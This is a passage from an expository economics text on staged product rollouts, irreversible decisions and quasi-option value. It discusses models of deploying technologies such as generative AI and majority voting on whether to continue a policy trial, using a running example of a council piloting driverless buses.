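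LinkedIn found that its staff were handling this trade-off badly. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. The average experiment went through four steps of about six days each, and in 2015 teams used more than 300 different sequences of steps. Many people believed that a small stage was always cheap. In the paper's example, a feature lowers revenue by 1%. Showing it to 50% of users for two days is enough to detect the loss. Showing it to 10% for two weeks is not enough, and it loses 40% more revenue. This smaller stage fails for the same reason as the council's trial in a tenth of the district.

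LinkedIn's solution was an explicit limit on risk. To calculate the risk of expanding a feature to more users, it multiplies the feature's relative effect on some measure by the proportion of users who would ever come across it and by the share of users in the next step. Suppose a feature lowers the number of messages sent by 4% among the half of users who come across it, and LinkedIn will tolerate an overall loss of 0.5%. The risk at 25% of users is 4% × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5%, so LinkedIn can expand the feature to 25% but not to 50%. Xu and colleagues also set minimum values for the two shares, so that a disastrous feature counts as too risky however few people it reaches.

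In practice nobody knows the true effect, so the software tests the data every day and moves to the largest permitted step among 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. It tolerates up to a 20% chance of moving up when the risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of stopping a feature that is safe enough. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, it recommends moving up. Xu and colleagues accept these settings, which would be reckless for a vaccine, because LinkedIn can identify bad features quickly.

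In a replay on data from 484 past experiments, the method would have taken 71% of them to the 50% step in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. It would have stopped the other 29% before that step, nearly a third of those at the first step.

The steps towards full release pause at 50% because a comparison is most precise when half the users have the new version and half the old. At 5%, the same precision takes about five times as many users in total. At 100%, no users of the old version are left for comparison. Full deployment therefore exposes only the harms that people can recognise without a comparison, although Gans assumes that it always exposes a harm. To show that RotaShield had caused intussusception, for example, investigators had to compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones.

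Microsoft uses groups of users called rings. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe four.

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Smallest change it can usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
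| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or more | 0.5% or less |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users, and waiting longer does not add that many. In the first ring, a second week adds only about 20% more users and lowers the smallest detectable change from 10% to 8%.

Xia and colleagues looked at several hundred rollouts of Office software in 2018 and found that a small first stage caught the large faults quickly but missed many smaller ones. In the two rings of staff who received the software first, 35% of rollouts significantly changed a basic measure of quality such as the crash rate, and most of those changes showed up within three days. In the two later rings, about 30% of rollouts did, mostly by amounts too small to detect in the staff rings.

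Engineers can also repair a product between stages, whereas Gans's regulator can only change its scale. Microsoft's Word team tested a new default layout for Android phones on outside volunteers. Most who commented liked it, but the data showed that the 70% of users who only read documents were using the app less, so the team redesigned the layout. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) allows such changes only before the 50% step, so that the final measurement covers the version everyone will get. Being able to make repairs is another reason to start small, since there is little point in exposing everyone to a version that will soon change.

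Later methods use evidence to set the size of each step. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), a paper from Uber, compared a fixed schedule of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% with one that exposed as many users as a set risk allowed. The tests used data from a harmless feature, with and without an artificial fault. The risk-based schedule found the fault after an average of 44 hours, compared with 58 for the fixed schedule, and released the harmless version in 52 hours instead of 67. Both exceeded the planned limit on losses in 12% of runs, so the risk-based schedule was faster but did not reduce the chance of a large loss.

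LinkedIn's method limits the risk of each step but does not track losses from earlier steps. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead sets a single budget for the whole release. A company might set the budget at 1,000 lost orders and accept at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. If it plans five stages, it can allow about a 1% chance at each. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and finds the largest group of users that keeps the chance of exceeding it within that stage's limit, up to half of the users available. The release can speed up if results are good, and it stops if the budget runs out.

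### Who pays for the evidence

All these methods add up gains and losses, so a good total doesn't show who bears the losses. In the Hib example, the planners expect the 1,585 children on the placebo to have about four more cases between them than they would have had with the vaccine. In return, the population as a whole can expect about 120 fewer cases than if everyone had received the vaccine without a trial. Most of the children who benefit are not yet born at the time of the trial.

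The 37,000 people in the council's first stage are in a similar position. They lose from it on average, while the other 63,000 wait and then share the benefits. Residents who are exposed in the first period and ride the buses in the second can expect to gain overall. But the benefits go to passengers and much of the damage falls on pedestrians, so someone who walks through the district and never takes a bus gets no later benefit to offset the risk.

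A council could respond by giving extra weight to expected losses in the first stage. Counting them double reduces the best first stage from 37,000 people to about 30,000, and even counting them five times only reduces it to about 21,000. In either case, some people still bear a risk so that others can learn from it.

A harm budget does not protect them either. Li and colleagues count the net effect on all users of the new version against the budget, so a feature that helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly may use up none of it. Harm to non-users counts only if the company decides to measure it.

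## What changes when harm is hard to reverse

In the last section, the council could always stop the harm by bringing back the ordinary buses. Suppose instead that it wants to build a road just for the driverless buses through an old wood. If the buses fail, the road will be useless, and the wood won't grow back within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

### A stricter test than expected value

Economists first studied this kind of decision for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore, when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth untouched. They showed that if people will learn more over time, it is not enough for the expected benefits of developing now to exceed the expected costs. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the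 irreversibility effect.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a numerical example that fits the road. Building it costs 1, including the loss of the wood. The driverless buses are equally likely to succeed or fail, and the road brings in 4 if they succeed and nothing if they fail, so building now has an expected gain of 1. By next year, results from other cities will show whether the buses succeed, regardless of what the council does. If the council waits, it has a 50% chance of building the road and gaining 3, and a 50% chance of leaving the wood alone and gaining nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 1.5, or 1.35 today if a gain next year counts for 90% of a gain now. So the council should wait, even though building now comfortably passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

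It should wait only because it can't undo the road. If it could recover the whole cost of 1 next year after a failure, building now would be worth 1.45, more than waiting.

Not all of the 1.35 comes from learning. Even a council that expected to learn nothing could build the road next year, and that would be worth 0.9. The other 0.45 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing an irreversible step when information will arrive before the next chance to take it. Traeger shows that the expected gain from building now has to exceed the sum of the two parts. A council that compared its expected gain of 1 with the quasi-option value alone would build too early. (Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book applied the theory of financial options to investment, use "option value" for a different number. In this example theirs is 0.35, the amount by which waiting beats building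 now.)

An irreversible project can still be worth doing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 paper: irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". They were replying to A. M. Freeman, who had disputed that the quasi-option value is always positive. They thought he had confused it with the net advantage of waiting, which can easily be negative. If the council valued next year's gains at only half of this year's, learning would still add 0.25 to the value of waiting, but waiting would be worth 0.25 less than building now.

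### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher and Hanemann did accept Freeman's second objection, that information may come from development itself. The council in the example learns from other cities. If no other city is trying the buses, the council learns nothing by waiting a year. Waiting is then worth 0.9 and building is worth 1, so the council should build. Fisher and Hanemann call learning by doing "dependent" and learning from research or the passage of time "independent". Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds when learning is independent, but dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

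The best amount to build first depends on how much the council must build to learn whether the buses work. Suppose building a tenth of the road now is enough. That tenth has an expected gain of 0.1, and the option to build the rest next year is worth nine-tenths of 1.35, for a total of about 1.32. If the council must build half the road before it learns anything, the total is about 1.18, which is still better than building the whole road at once. Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, reveals everything, in which case the best start is the smallest possible.

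A small start can make sense even for a project that would lose on average if built all at once. If a successful road brings in only 1.5, building all of it now loses 0.25 on average, and a council that couldn't learn more would leave the wood alone for good. But building a tenth now, and the rest only after a success, gains about 0.18 on average.

Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were the minority in environmental policy. They accepted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. But most disputes over development are about what it would destroy, and biologists can learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, without clearing the land it grows on. Somebody still has to decide to do that research and pay for it.

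Real projects often involve both. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, give the example of a holiday village in an unspoilt landscape. Researchers can interview local people and likely tourists beforehand, but the more of the village a developer builds, the sooner everyone finds out what they think of it. In their model, the chance of learning the truth before the next decision is

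q + λD,

where D is the share of the land developed now, q is the chance that research alone will settle the question, and λ is the most that development can add to it.

Suppose that leaving a whole landscape undeveloped costs the owner 0.25 in lost income this period. Next period, preserving it will be worth either 1 more or 2 less than developing it, with equal probability. Research has a 40% chance of showing which in time. With research alone, the owner has a 20% chance of learning that the land is worth keeping, which is too small to justify losing 0.25, so the owner develops everything. But suppose development also reveals information, raising the 40% chance by up to 40 percentage points in proportion to the share of land developed. The owner then does best to develop 62.5% of the land and keep the rest. Developing that much raises the chance of learning the truth to 65%, and so the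 chance of learning that the land is worth keeping to 32.5%, which is enough to justify the income lost on the remaining land.

So the owner preserves more than a third of the landscape because building offers a chance to learn. That chance can also lead to more building. If preservation costs only 0.1 this period, the owner would keep everything if research were the only way to learn, but develops a quarter when building can also provide information. In both cases, the owner builds less when research is better. When preservation costs 0.25, for example, raising the chance of a research finding from 40% to 45% increases the share kept from 37.5% to about 44%.

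### How much to deploy when the buses must stay

Gans applies the same reasoning to a regulator who cannot scale a product back after releasing it. The council, for example, may have sold its ordinary buses, and the drivers may have found other jobs. The benefit b is again 1 per period, the damage d is 4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. As before, x is both the share of the district in the first stage and the chance of discovering that the buses are dangerous, if they are. But after discovering the danger, the council can now only stop the buses from spreading further.

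Assuming that it extends the service to the whole district after a quiet first stage, the council can expect

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x),

where μ is the probability that the buses are dangerous. The first part is the value of running buses in a share x of the district now and everywhere next period, regardless of what happens in between. The second part is the value of a warning. With probability μx the buses are dangerous and the council finds out. It is too late for the streets that already have them, but the council can spare the other 1 − x of the district a net loss of d − b.

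When the council could withdraw the buses, a warning protected the whole district, so the second part contained x in place of x(1 − x). This small change removes the all-or-nothing result. A small stage seldom produces a warning, and a large one leaves few people for the warning to protect. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one-half, and the total is largest when

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

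A council that expects to break even in the first period (μ = 0.25) should therefore start with half the district. It should start with more than half if it expects a gain, and less than half if it expects a loss.

| Probability that the buses are dangerous | Best first stage if the council can withdraw them | Best first stage if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
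| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

Full deployment is now best only when μ is below about 0.15, and above about 0.29 the council should not start at all. At that upper limit the best first stage does not dwindle gradually. It drops from about 41% of the district to nothing, because beyond it a trial of any size loses more than its evidence is worth. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a different formula for the best first stage, and an upper limit that comes to 0.33 in this example, but neither follows from the sum in his own proof.)

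In the last section, a council at μ = 0.3 could expect to gain 0.43 by deploying fully. If it cannot withdraw the buses, it can expect to lose 0.38. The limit of 0.29 is still above 0.25, the highest μ that a council with no chance to learn should accept. The chance to learn therefore makes a somewhat pessimistic council willing to try the buses in part of the district, but it makes an optimistic one more cautious. At μ = 0.2, a council that could learn nothing would deploy everywhere at once, while one that can learn should hold back about a third.

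Whether a deployment can be reversed is often a matter of chance. If the council has a probability η of being unable to withdraw the buses, the best first stage is the value of x from the formula divided by η, up to the whole district, provided the plan has a positive expected value at that size. At μ = 0.25, a council with an even chance of being stuck should deploy everywhere, while one certain to be stuck should deploy in half the district. At μ = 0.3, the first council should start with about 75% of the district and the second should not start at all.

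The council can also pay to make sure it can withdraw the driverless buses, for instance by keeping the old buses in a depot. At μ = 0.25, the best plan is worth 0.68 if the council can withdraw the driverless buses and 0.17 if it cannot, so guaranteeing that it can is worth about half of one period's full benefit. Gans similarly recommends that governments fund research on AI designs that the market is neglecting, because by the time a harm appears, developers may have pushed one design so far that regulators have no alternative. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, where military priorities, rather than safety or efficiency, influenced which kind of reactor the industry adopted.

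### Harm that stays and harm that spreads

The formula also covers products that the council can withdraw but that permanently harm the first people exposed. Suppose dangerous buses make a whine that permanently damages the hearing of everyone along the route within the first period, and further exposure does no more damage. A warning comes too late for the streets that already have the buses, but it lets the council protect the hearing of the other 1 − x of the district. Stopping the service in the first streets would not restore anyone's hearing, so the council may as well keep running it there for the benefit b. Each term in the sum is then the same as for buses that the council cannot remove.

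If the council withdrew the buses anyway, for example to protect families who move in later, the people already harmed would also lose the service. After a warning, each of them would be left with a loss of d instead of d − b. At μ = 0.25, this reduces the best first stage from 50% of the district to 37.5%.

Deaths are irreversible too, but they have a different effect in this model. The council can count the whole loss in the period when someone dies, and dangerous buses kill more people in every further period they run. Withdrawing them therefore still protects everyone who is left, including people in the streets that had the buses first. Putting a high value on life makes d larger, so the probability of danger must be lower for a trial to be acceptable. But that alone doesn't make a partial first stage better than a full one, and the arithmetic is the same as in the last section.

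Some harms do not stay where the first stage put them. Traeger includes the spread of invasive species in his list of irreversible changes, and a few escaped animals can eventually occupy a whole region. A malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next could do the same. Suppose that a dangerous product escapes with probability x during the first stage, and that from the next period the whole district has it, wherever the council first allowed it. The council gets its warning, but there is nobody left to protect. The second part of the formula vanishes, leaving

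(x + δ)(b − μd).

Here a partial first stage is never best. The council should release the product everywhere at once if μ is below 0.25, and not at all if μ is above 0.25. Trying it on a tenth of the district is no safer per person exposed, and the council learns nothing it can use, because only the disaster itself would reveal the danger.

A council facing this kind of harm needs evidence from a source other than a trial. If a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous product within one period, a council at μ = 0.2 can expect 0.45 from waiting for the result and 0.38 from releasing the product at once. At μ = 0.3, it can expect 0.23 from waiting, but an expected loss of 0.38 from releasing at once. A trial becomes useful again if near misses tend to reveal the danger before anything escapes, which is one reason to run it on an island or on a computer with no network connection.

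### A slow start for fast-growing technology

Acemoglu and Lensman make the most detailed argument for going slowly. They model an economy switching to a technology like generative AI, one industry at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, every industry using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning.

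Two of the model's assumptions matter especially. The first is that society gets no lesser warning before the disaster. The second is that the disaster comes no sooner if more industries have adopted the technology, so society learns by waiting. If μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at a yearly rate of λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster occurs. The council's belief in good buses fell by the same formula while it waited for a success, but here the absence of news is reassuring.

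An industry should switch to the new technology once its current gain from the technology exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the present value of everything it would lose if it couldn't.

In the numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. The probability of a disaster starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the new technology cannot then switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output.

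Take the twentieth year, with no disaster so far and a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year. The probability of a disaster has fallen to about 8%, and an industry using the new technology has about a 0.2% chance of getting stuck in the coming year. Output is 13% higher with the new technology than with the old. If damage would equal the industry's output, getting stuck would cost it the equivalent of 50 years of production with the old technology. Multiplied by 0.2%, that is an expected loss of about 11% of a year's output, so the industry should switch. If damage would be twice its output, the expected loss is about 27% and it should wait. Their formula gives this path for the economy as a whole:

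| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Industries that should have adopted, if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up. An industry's expected loss depends on the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. When the probability falls from 4% to 2%, society can tolerate roughly twice the damage, which allows many industries to adopt the technology at once.

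In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly from about the third decade. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage grows as fast as the benefits do. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more relative to the present. At 2.6% growth and a 4% discount rate, everything an industry will ever produce with the new technology is worth about 71 times this year's output. At 3.8% growth, it is worth 500 times as much as this year's output. A year's delay gives up one year's gain in either case, but the loss from getting stuck with the technology is multiplied by 71 or by 500.

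The figure of 500 is a reason for caution about the result, since it depends on the new technology growing at 3.8% forever and on a discount rate only slightly higher. The assumption that damage grows with capability is just as important. In the *Online Appendix* to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), fixing damage at its initial level in the same example leads to much faster adoption, and faster growth then speeds it up further. Faster growth also speeds up adoption if the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that many of the suspected dangers of generative AI increase with its abilities. For example, better language makes disinformation more convincing.

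The result that adoption speeds up over time (convexity) is less robust than the result that adoption is gradual. Convexity comes from assuming that industries differ in how much damage they would suffer. The appendix shows that if they differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

Private firms would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, the damage is four times a firm's output, but the firm counts only twice its output. By the model's formula, every industry would then adopt the slower-growing technology by about year 31 instead of year 43, and the faster-growing one by about year 40 instead of year 59. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax for each industry. Where that is impractical, they suggest barring the industries with the greatest potential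 for harm from using the technology until a disaster is unlikely enough.

### Waiting or doing

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend going slowly and Gans generally favours speed, although both analyses assume a risk-neutral decision maker and allow for technologies that nobody can withdraw. They differ mainly over whether evidence comes from waiting or from use, and the council's model shows how much this difference matters. The table compares three cases in which the council can never withdraw the buses. In one, it learns nothing. In another, it has a 50% chance of detecting a danger by waiting one period. In the third, it has a 50% chance of detecting a danger if it deploys fully, and a proportionally smaller chance if it deploys less.

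| Probability that the buses are dangerous | Best first stage with no learning | With learning by waiting | With learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| 24% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| 26% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 20%, two councils that agree on the danger and the benefits, and that deployment can't be reversed, should do nearly opposite things only because they expect to learn in different ways. At 20% and 24%, the council that learns by doing should still hold back part of the district, while a council with no prospect of learning would deploy everywhere. The chance to learn leads it to deploy more only at 26%. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, which concludes that real-world learning turns the case for precaution "on its head", is therefore too strong for irreversible deployment.

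Acemoglu and Lensman argue that society can learn by waiting because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. That seems reasonable for dangers that researchers can demonstrate on a few machines, such as help with hacking, but less so for effects on schools or jobs, which may not exist until many people use the technology. They also assume that the disaster that reveals a technology's harmful uses would arrive on the same date even if no industry had ever adopted it, which seems odd. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse or increase the risk, and that trying the technology in a few industries first could then be worthwhile, but they leave that to future work.

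Gans's assumption is also extreme, because in his model a council that deploys nothing learns nothing. The model has only two periods, which leaves out one advantage of starting small. Gans suggests that with more periods, a pessimistic regulator might keep adoption low until enough periods had passed without observed harm to justify an increase. The evidence would then depend on both scale and time, as it did for RotaShield.

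Whether a decision-maker can get evidence by waiting also depends on who is deciding. Washington's council can wait for results from Waymo's other cities, but the cities as a group can get results only if the cars are used in some of them.

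## How a group votes on continuing a trial

In every model so far, the council acts as one person with one set of interests. Suppose instead that each of the five councillors represents a different neighbourhood. The driverless buses might run well in neighbourhoods with wide, straight roads but be useless in those with steep lanes full of parked cars. The council still has to choose one kind of bus for the whole district, so a neighbourhood that benefits from the trial can't keep the new buses if the others vote to end it.

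In 1991 the economists Fernandez and Rodrik showed that voters may reject a reform that most of them would support once it was in place, because they don't know beforehand who will gain. In their model a reform is permanent once adopted. In Strulovici's model, voters find out one by one whether they gain, and they vote again as they learn.

### Sure winners and unsure voters

Strulovici's model has an odd number of voters, N. Each voter faces the same payoffs as the lone council, with s, g and λ as before, but the risky option may be good for some voters and bad for others. It is good for each voter with probability p, independently of the others.

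Everyone can see every success. A neighbourhood's first success shows that the buses are good for it and makes it a sure winner, but is no evidence about whether they are good for other neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods that have not had a success are unsure voters, and their belief p falls the longer they go without one.

At each moment, the voters decide by simple majority whether to continue. Sure winners always vote to continue, and each unsure voter votes as if their own vote would decide the outcome. Stopping is final, as it was for the lone council. If sure winners become a majority, they keep the driverless buses permanently.

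In the earlier case, a good driverless service is worth only twice the old one (s = 1, g = 2, r = 1 and λ = 10). The lone council's cut-off was 0.083 and the myopic cut-off was 0.5. Because r is 1, keeping the ordinary buses for ever is worth 1 today.

### Two ways to lose control

A voter in a group faces two risks that a lone decision maker does not, which Strulovici calls the loser trap and winner frustration. In the loser trap, a majority keeps the risky option although it harms some members. In winner frustration, a majority ends the risky option although it benefits some members. He measures each as the voter's expected loss compared with having sole control. The loser trap covers the time when the group uses the risky option and the voter would have chosen the safe one, and winner frustration covers the opposite case. Together they account for the whole difference between what a voter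 can expect as the sole decision maker and as one member of the group.

The loser trap is easiest to see when two neighbourhoods are sure winners and three are unsure. One more success will give the winners a majority. An unsure neighbourhood is then indifferent between stopping and going on when

pg + λp(g − s)/r − 2λp(s − pg)/r = s.

Without the third term, this is the same as the lone council's condition. The third term represents the loser trap. Each of the two other unsure neighbourhoods succeeds at an expected rate of λp. If either succeeds before this one does, this one will permanently get an expected pg a year instead of s.

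The solution is a belief of about 0.29. At that belief, the driverless buses bring the neighbourhood an expected 0.57 a year instead of 1, a loss of 0.43. The neighbourhood's own successes arrive at an expected rate of 2.87 a year, and each would add 1 to the value of its future. Successes in the other two neighbourhoods arrive twice as often, and each would subtract 0.43. Continuing therefore brings a net gain of 0.43 a year, which equals the loss. At the lone decision maker's cut-off of 0.083, the expected harm from the other neighbourhoods' successes would exceed the expected gain from its own.

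Winner frustration matters more when there are fewer winners. Suppose there is only one winner, and the unsure neighbourhoods' belief is about 0.31. If one of them has a success, it becomes the second winner, but the three still unsure can outvote both winners. They will end the trial about four days later, when their belief falls to 0.29, unless one of them succeeds first, which has about a 10% chance of happening. So the success adds only 0.11 to the value of that neighbourhood's future, whereas it would add 1 for a lone decision maker.

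### Why one success encourages the others

With these numbers, the five voters stop at a belief of 0.35 if there are no winners, at 0.31 if there is one and at 0.29 if there are two. Strulovici proves that, in general, as long as unsure voters are in the majority, each new winner lowers the cut-off, which always lies above the lone decision maker's cut-off and below the myopic one.

Unsure voters become more willing to continue the trial as they get closer to being outvoted. To see why, suppose instead that a new winner made them want to stop at once. Below the myopic cut-off, an unsure voter expects to lose from the buses in the meantime and continues only in the hope of becoming a winner. If any success ended the trial, the voter's own success would end it too, so the voter would have had no reason to continue even before the new winner appeared.

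Another neighbourhood's success therefore helps an unsure voter in one way, by making a later success of the voter's own more likely to last. At a belief of 0.4, an unsure neighbourhood's future is worth 1.03 with one winner and 1.04 with two. With three winners it drops to 0.80, because the neighbourhood can no longer get the ordinary buses back. The third success hurts even a fairly optimistic unsure voter, reducing the value from 1.27 to 1.20 at a belief of 0.6. That voter wants the trial to continue for now, but can no longer end it later if their own neighbourhood has no success.

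Keeping a success secret doesn't help much either. Strulovici shows that the outcome is the same if each voter sees only their own results. Winners want others to know they have won, since that prolongs the trial, and they can show it by voting to continue when the unsure voters vote to stop. The unsure voters can then count the winners and decide whether to carry on.

### Refusing free information

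As λ grows, evidence arrives faster, a trial takes less time, and a lone decision maker's cut-off falls to zero. A group can still refuse such a trial, because faster evidence removes the losses from waiting but not the loser trap.

Suppose again that the winners are one short of a majority, so that each unsure voter has (N − 1)/2 other unsure voters to worry about. When learning is very fast, the income lost during the trial hardly matters, and an unsure voter only weighs a success of their own against a success by someone else:

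g − s = ((N − 1)/2)(s − pg).

Solving for p gives the cut-off

p = ((N + 1)s/g − 2) / (N − 1).

With five neighbourhoods voting and g = 2s, the cut-off is 0.25. The next success is equally likely to come to any of the three unsure neighbourhoods. If s is 1, a neighbourhood gains 1 if the success is its own and loses 0.5 if it goes to either of the other two, so at 0.25 the possible gains and losses balance. Below that belief, the five neighbourhoods refuse even a trial that costs nothing and would tell each of them whether it benefits. With 101 neighbourhoods, the cut-off is 0.49. Each unsure neighbourhood then loses only 0.02 if the next success goes to another, but there are 50 others it could go to, which offsets its own chance of gaining 1.

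These figures depend on successes still coming one at a time, however quickly, so that voters can stop in between. If everyone found out at the same moment, the five voters would refuse at any belief below about 0.38, because anyone who wanted to know their own result would have to accept everyone else's.

Small groups with a lot to gain don't refuse if learning is fast enough. When N is no more than 2g/s − 1, the cut-off falls to zero as learning speeds up, as it does for a lone decision maker. This covers groups of up to three if the good service is worth twice the old one, and up to 19 if it is worth ten times as much.

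Group size also affects the cut-off at ordinary speeds of learning. With λ back at 10 and the winners one short of a majority, the cut-off is 0.18 for three voters, 0.29 for five and 0.49 for 101. In a very large group, voters behave almost as if they could learn nothing, because hardly any of them will ever have the deciding vote. But when the winners still need several more successes, adding voters can make a group more willing to continue, because a larger group is likely to contain more eventual winners.

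If buses that are good in one neighbourhood tend to be good in all of them, both risks shrink. The five also learn faster, because each neighbourhood's experience is evidence about the others.

### What would be best for the five

The utilitarian optimum here counts only the welfare of the five neighbourhoods. The comparison below with majority voting starts from a belief of 0.5.

| Sure winners so far | Majority vote stops at a belief of | Day | Utilitarian optimum stops at a belief of | Day |
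|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 22 | 0.26 | 39 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 29 | 0.14 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 33 | 0.03 | 133 |
| 3 or more | Never | – | Never | – |

The majority stops too early for two reasons. Unsure voters ignore what the winners would lose, and they gain less from learning than a planner would, because they may not be able to act on what they learn. The gap is widest when there are two winners. A third winner would make the driverless buses better for the five in total, with at least 6 a year instead of 5, so it is worth waiting a long time to see whether one appears. The unsure voters wait only until day 33, because a third winner would probably be bad news for two of them.

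Of a hundred councils that start at 0.5, about 27 see no success by day 22 and give up. In six or seven of those, the buses would have been good for at least three of the five neighbourhoods.

Strulovici concludes that majorities always try the risky option too little in this model, but his proof covers only the period when unsure voters are in control. Once winners are in the majority, they can keep the risky option for too long. Suppose the ordinary buses are worth 1 a year to each of the five neighbourhoods, and a good new service is worth 1.5. Three winners then get 4.5 a year together, less than the 5 that all five would get from the ordinary buses. When the other two neighbourhoods have gone long enough without a success, the council ought to stop, but the three winners will vote to go on.

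### Choosing a quorum

A council could try to correct these mistakes by changing the quorum, which here means the number of votes needed to continue. If continuing takes all five votes, there is no loser trap, because any neighbourhood can bring the old buses back. The five would then always agree to a free, instant trial, but they would keep the driverless buses only if all five turned out to be winners, which at a belief of 0.5 happens one time in 32. Three winners would be enough to justify the buses, and there would be at least three half the time. If a single vote is enough to continue, winner frustration disappears and the loser trap is at its worst.

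Strulovici proves that for any two fixed quorums, each does better than the other in some circumstances, so none is always best. This is partly because the number of winners needed to make the group better off in total depends on how much each winner gains. In the group of five, one winner is enough if a good service is worth ten times the old one, but all five must win if it is worth only 1.2 times as much. The quorum also affects whether voters will agree to start the trial, and a low one that would make good use of the results can deter them.

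Requiring a unanimous vote to continue, which is meant to make a trial safer, can also shorten it. In the first section's main example, a good service was worth ten times the old one. If one of three voters is a sure winner, the other two continue under majority rule until their belief falls to about 0.011. If continuing needs all three votes, they stop at 0.052 or earlier, because a success is worth little to a voter when any other voter can end the trial.

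His solution is a quorum that rises over time. While a trial runs, the belief of voters who have had no success falls on a timetable that the council can calculate on the first day. It therefore knows in advance when stopping becomes the utilitarian optimum with no winners, with one and with two. In the example, it can let the trial run without any votes until day 39, then require one vote to continue, two from day 66 and three from day 133. The winners can keep the buses for exactly as long as their number justifies it. Unsure voters never want to continue for longer than that, so they do not disrupt the schedule.

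Before the trial starts, all five would agree to this schedule, because none of them knows who will win and so each does best with the rule that maximises the total. They would not agree to it later, because when the unsure voters get to choose, they pick a rule that suits themselves and ignore the winners. Strulovici shows that a procedure in which the voters choose the next quorum and the date of the next vote as they go along can't always reach the utilitarian optimum. In practice, the quorum may also move in the opposite direction to the schedule if winners use their gains to lobby for keeping the policy.

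Winners could instead share some of their gains. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules*, which models a committee bargaining over a risky reform, finds that if no member has a veto, even a little redistribution makes the best policy a possible outcome under any voting rule. If a member has a veto, the committee has to be able to redistribute more. Strulovici is less hopeful about such payments because, if it takes several winners to pay for an unsure voter's support, each will be tempted to leave the cost to the others.

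### Voting in the laboratory

The rising quorum assumes that voters make no mistakes. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a simplified version of the problem on 96 students at George Mason University, in groups of three. Each player was equally likely to be a high type or a low type. If the group adopted a risky project, high types would get 500 tokens and low types 50. If it chose the safe project, everybody got 350. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

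The group first voted on whether to start. Each high type then had a 50% chance of receiving a signal that revealed their type, and low types never received one. After a second vote, the high types who were still unsure had another 50% chance, and a third vote decided which project the group would adopt. A player who had received no signal had a one in three chance of being a high type after the first round of signals and a one in five chance after the second. Everyone could see who had received a signal.

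In half the sessions, the students decided all three votes by simple majority. In the other half, they skipped the second vote, so any project that had started went on to the final vote. Skipping the second vote was in theory the best rule. It is a simple case of a rising quorum, since a project needs no votes in the middle and two out of three at the end.

The theory predicted that majority groups would choose wrongly when exactly one player had received a signal. The other two would vote to stop, for fear that one of them would become a second winner and the other would be outvoted and stuck with the risky project. With no signals, the group would continue. In Strulovici's model, by contrast, one player's success makes the others more willing to continue. The predictions differ because here the signals arrive together and the next vote is final. If everyone had voted as predicted, groups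 under majority rule would have earned on average about 32 tokens more than from the safe project, and groups without the middle vote about 47 more.

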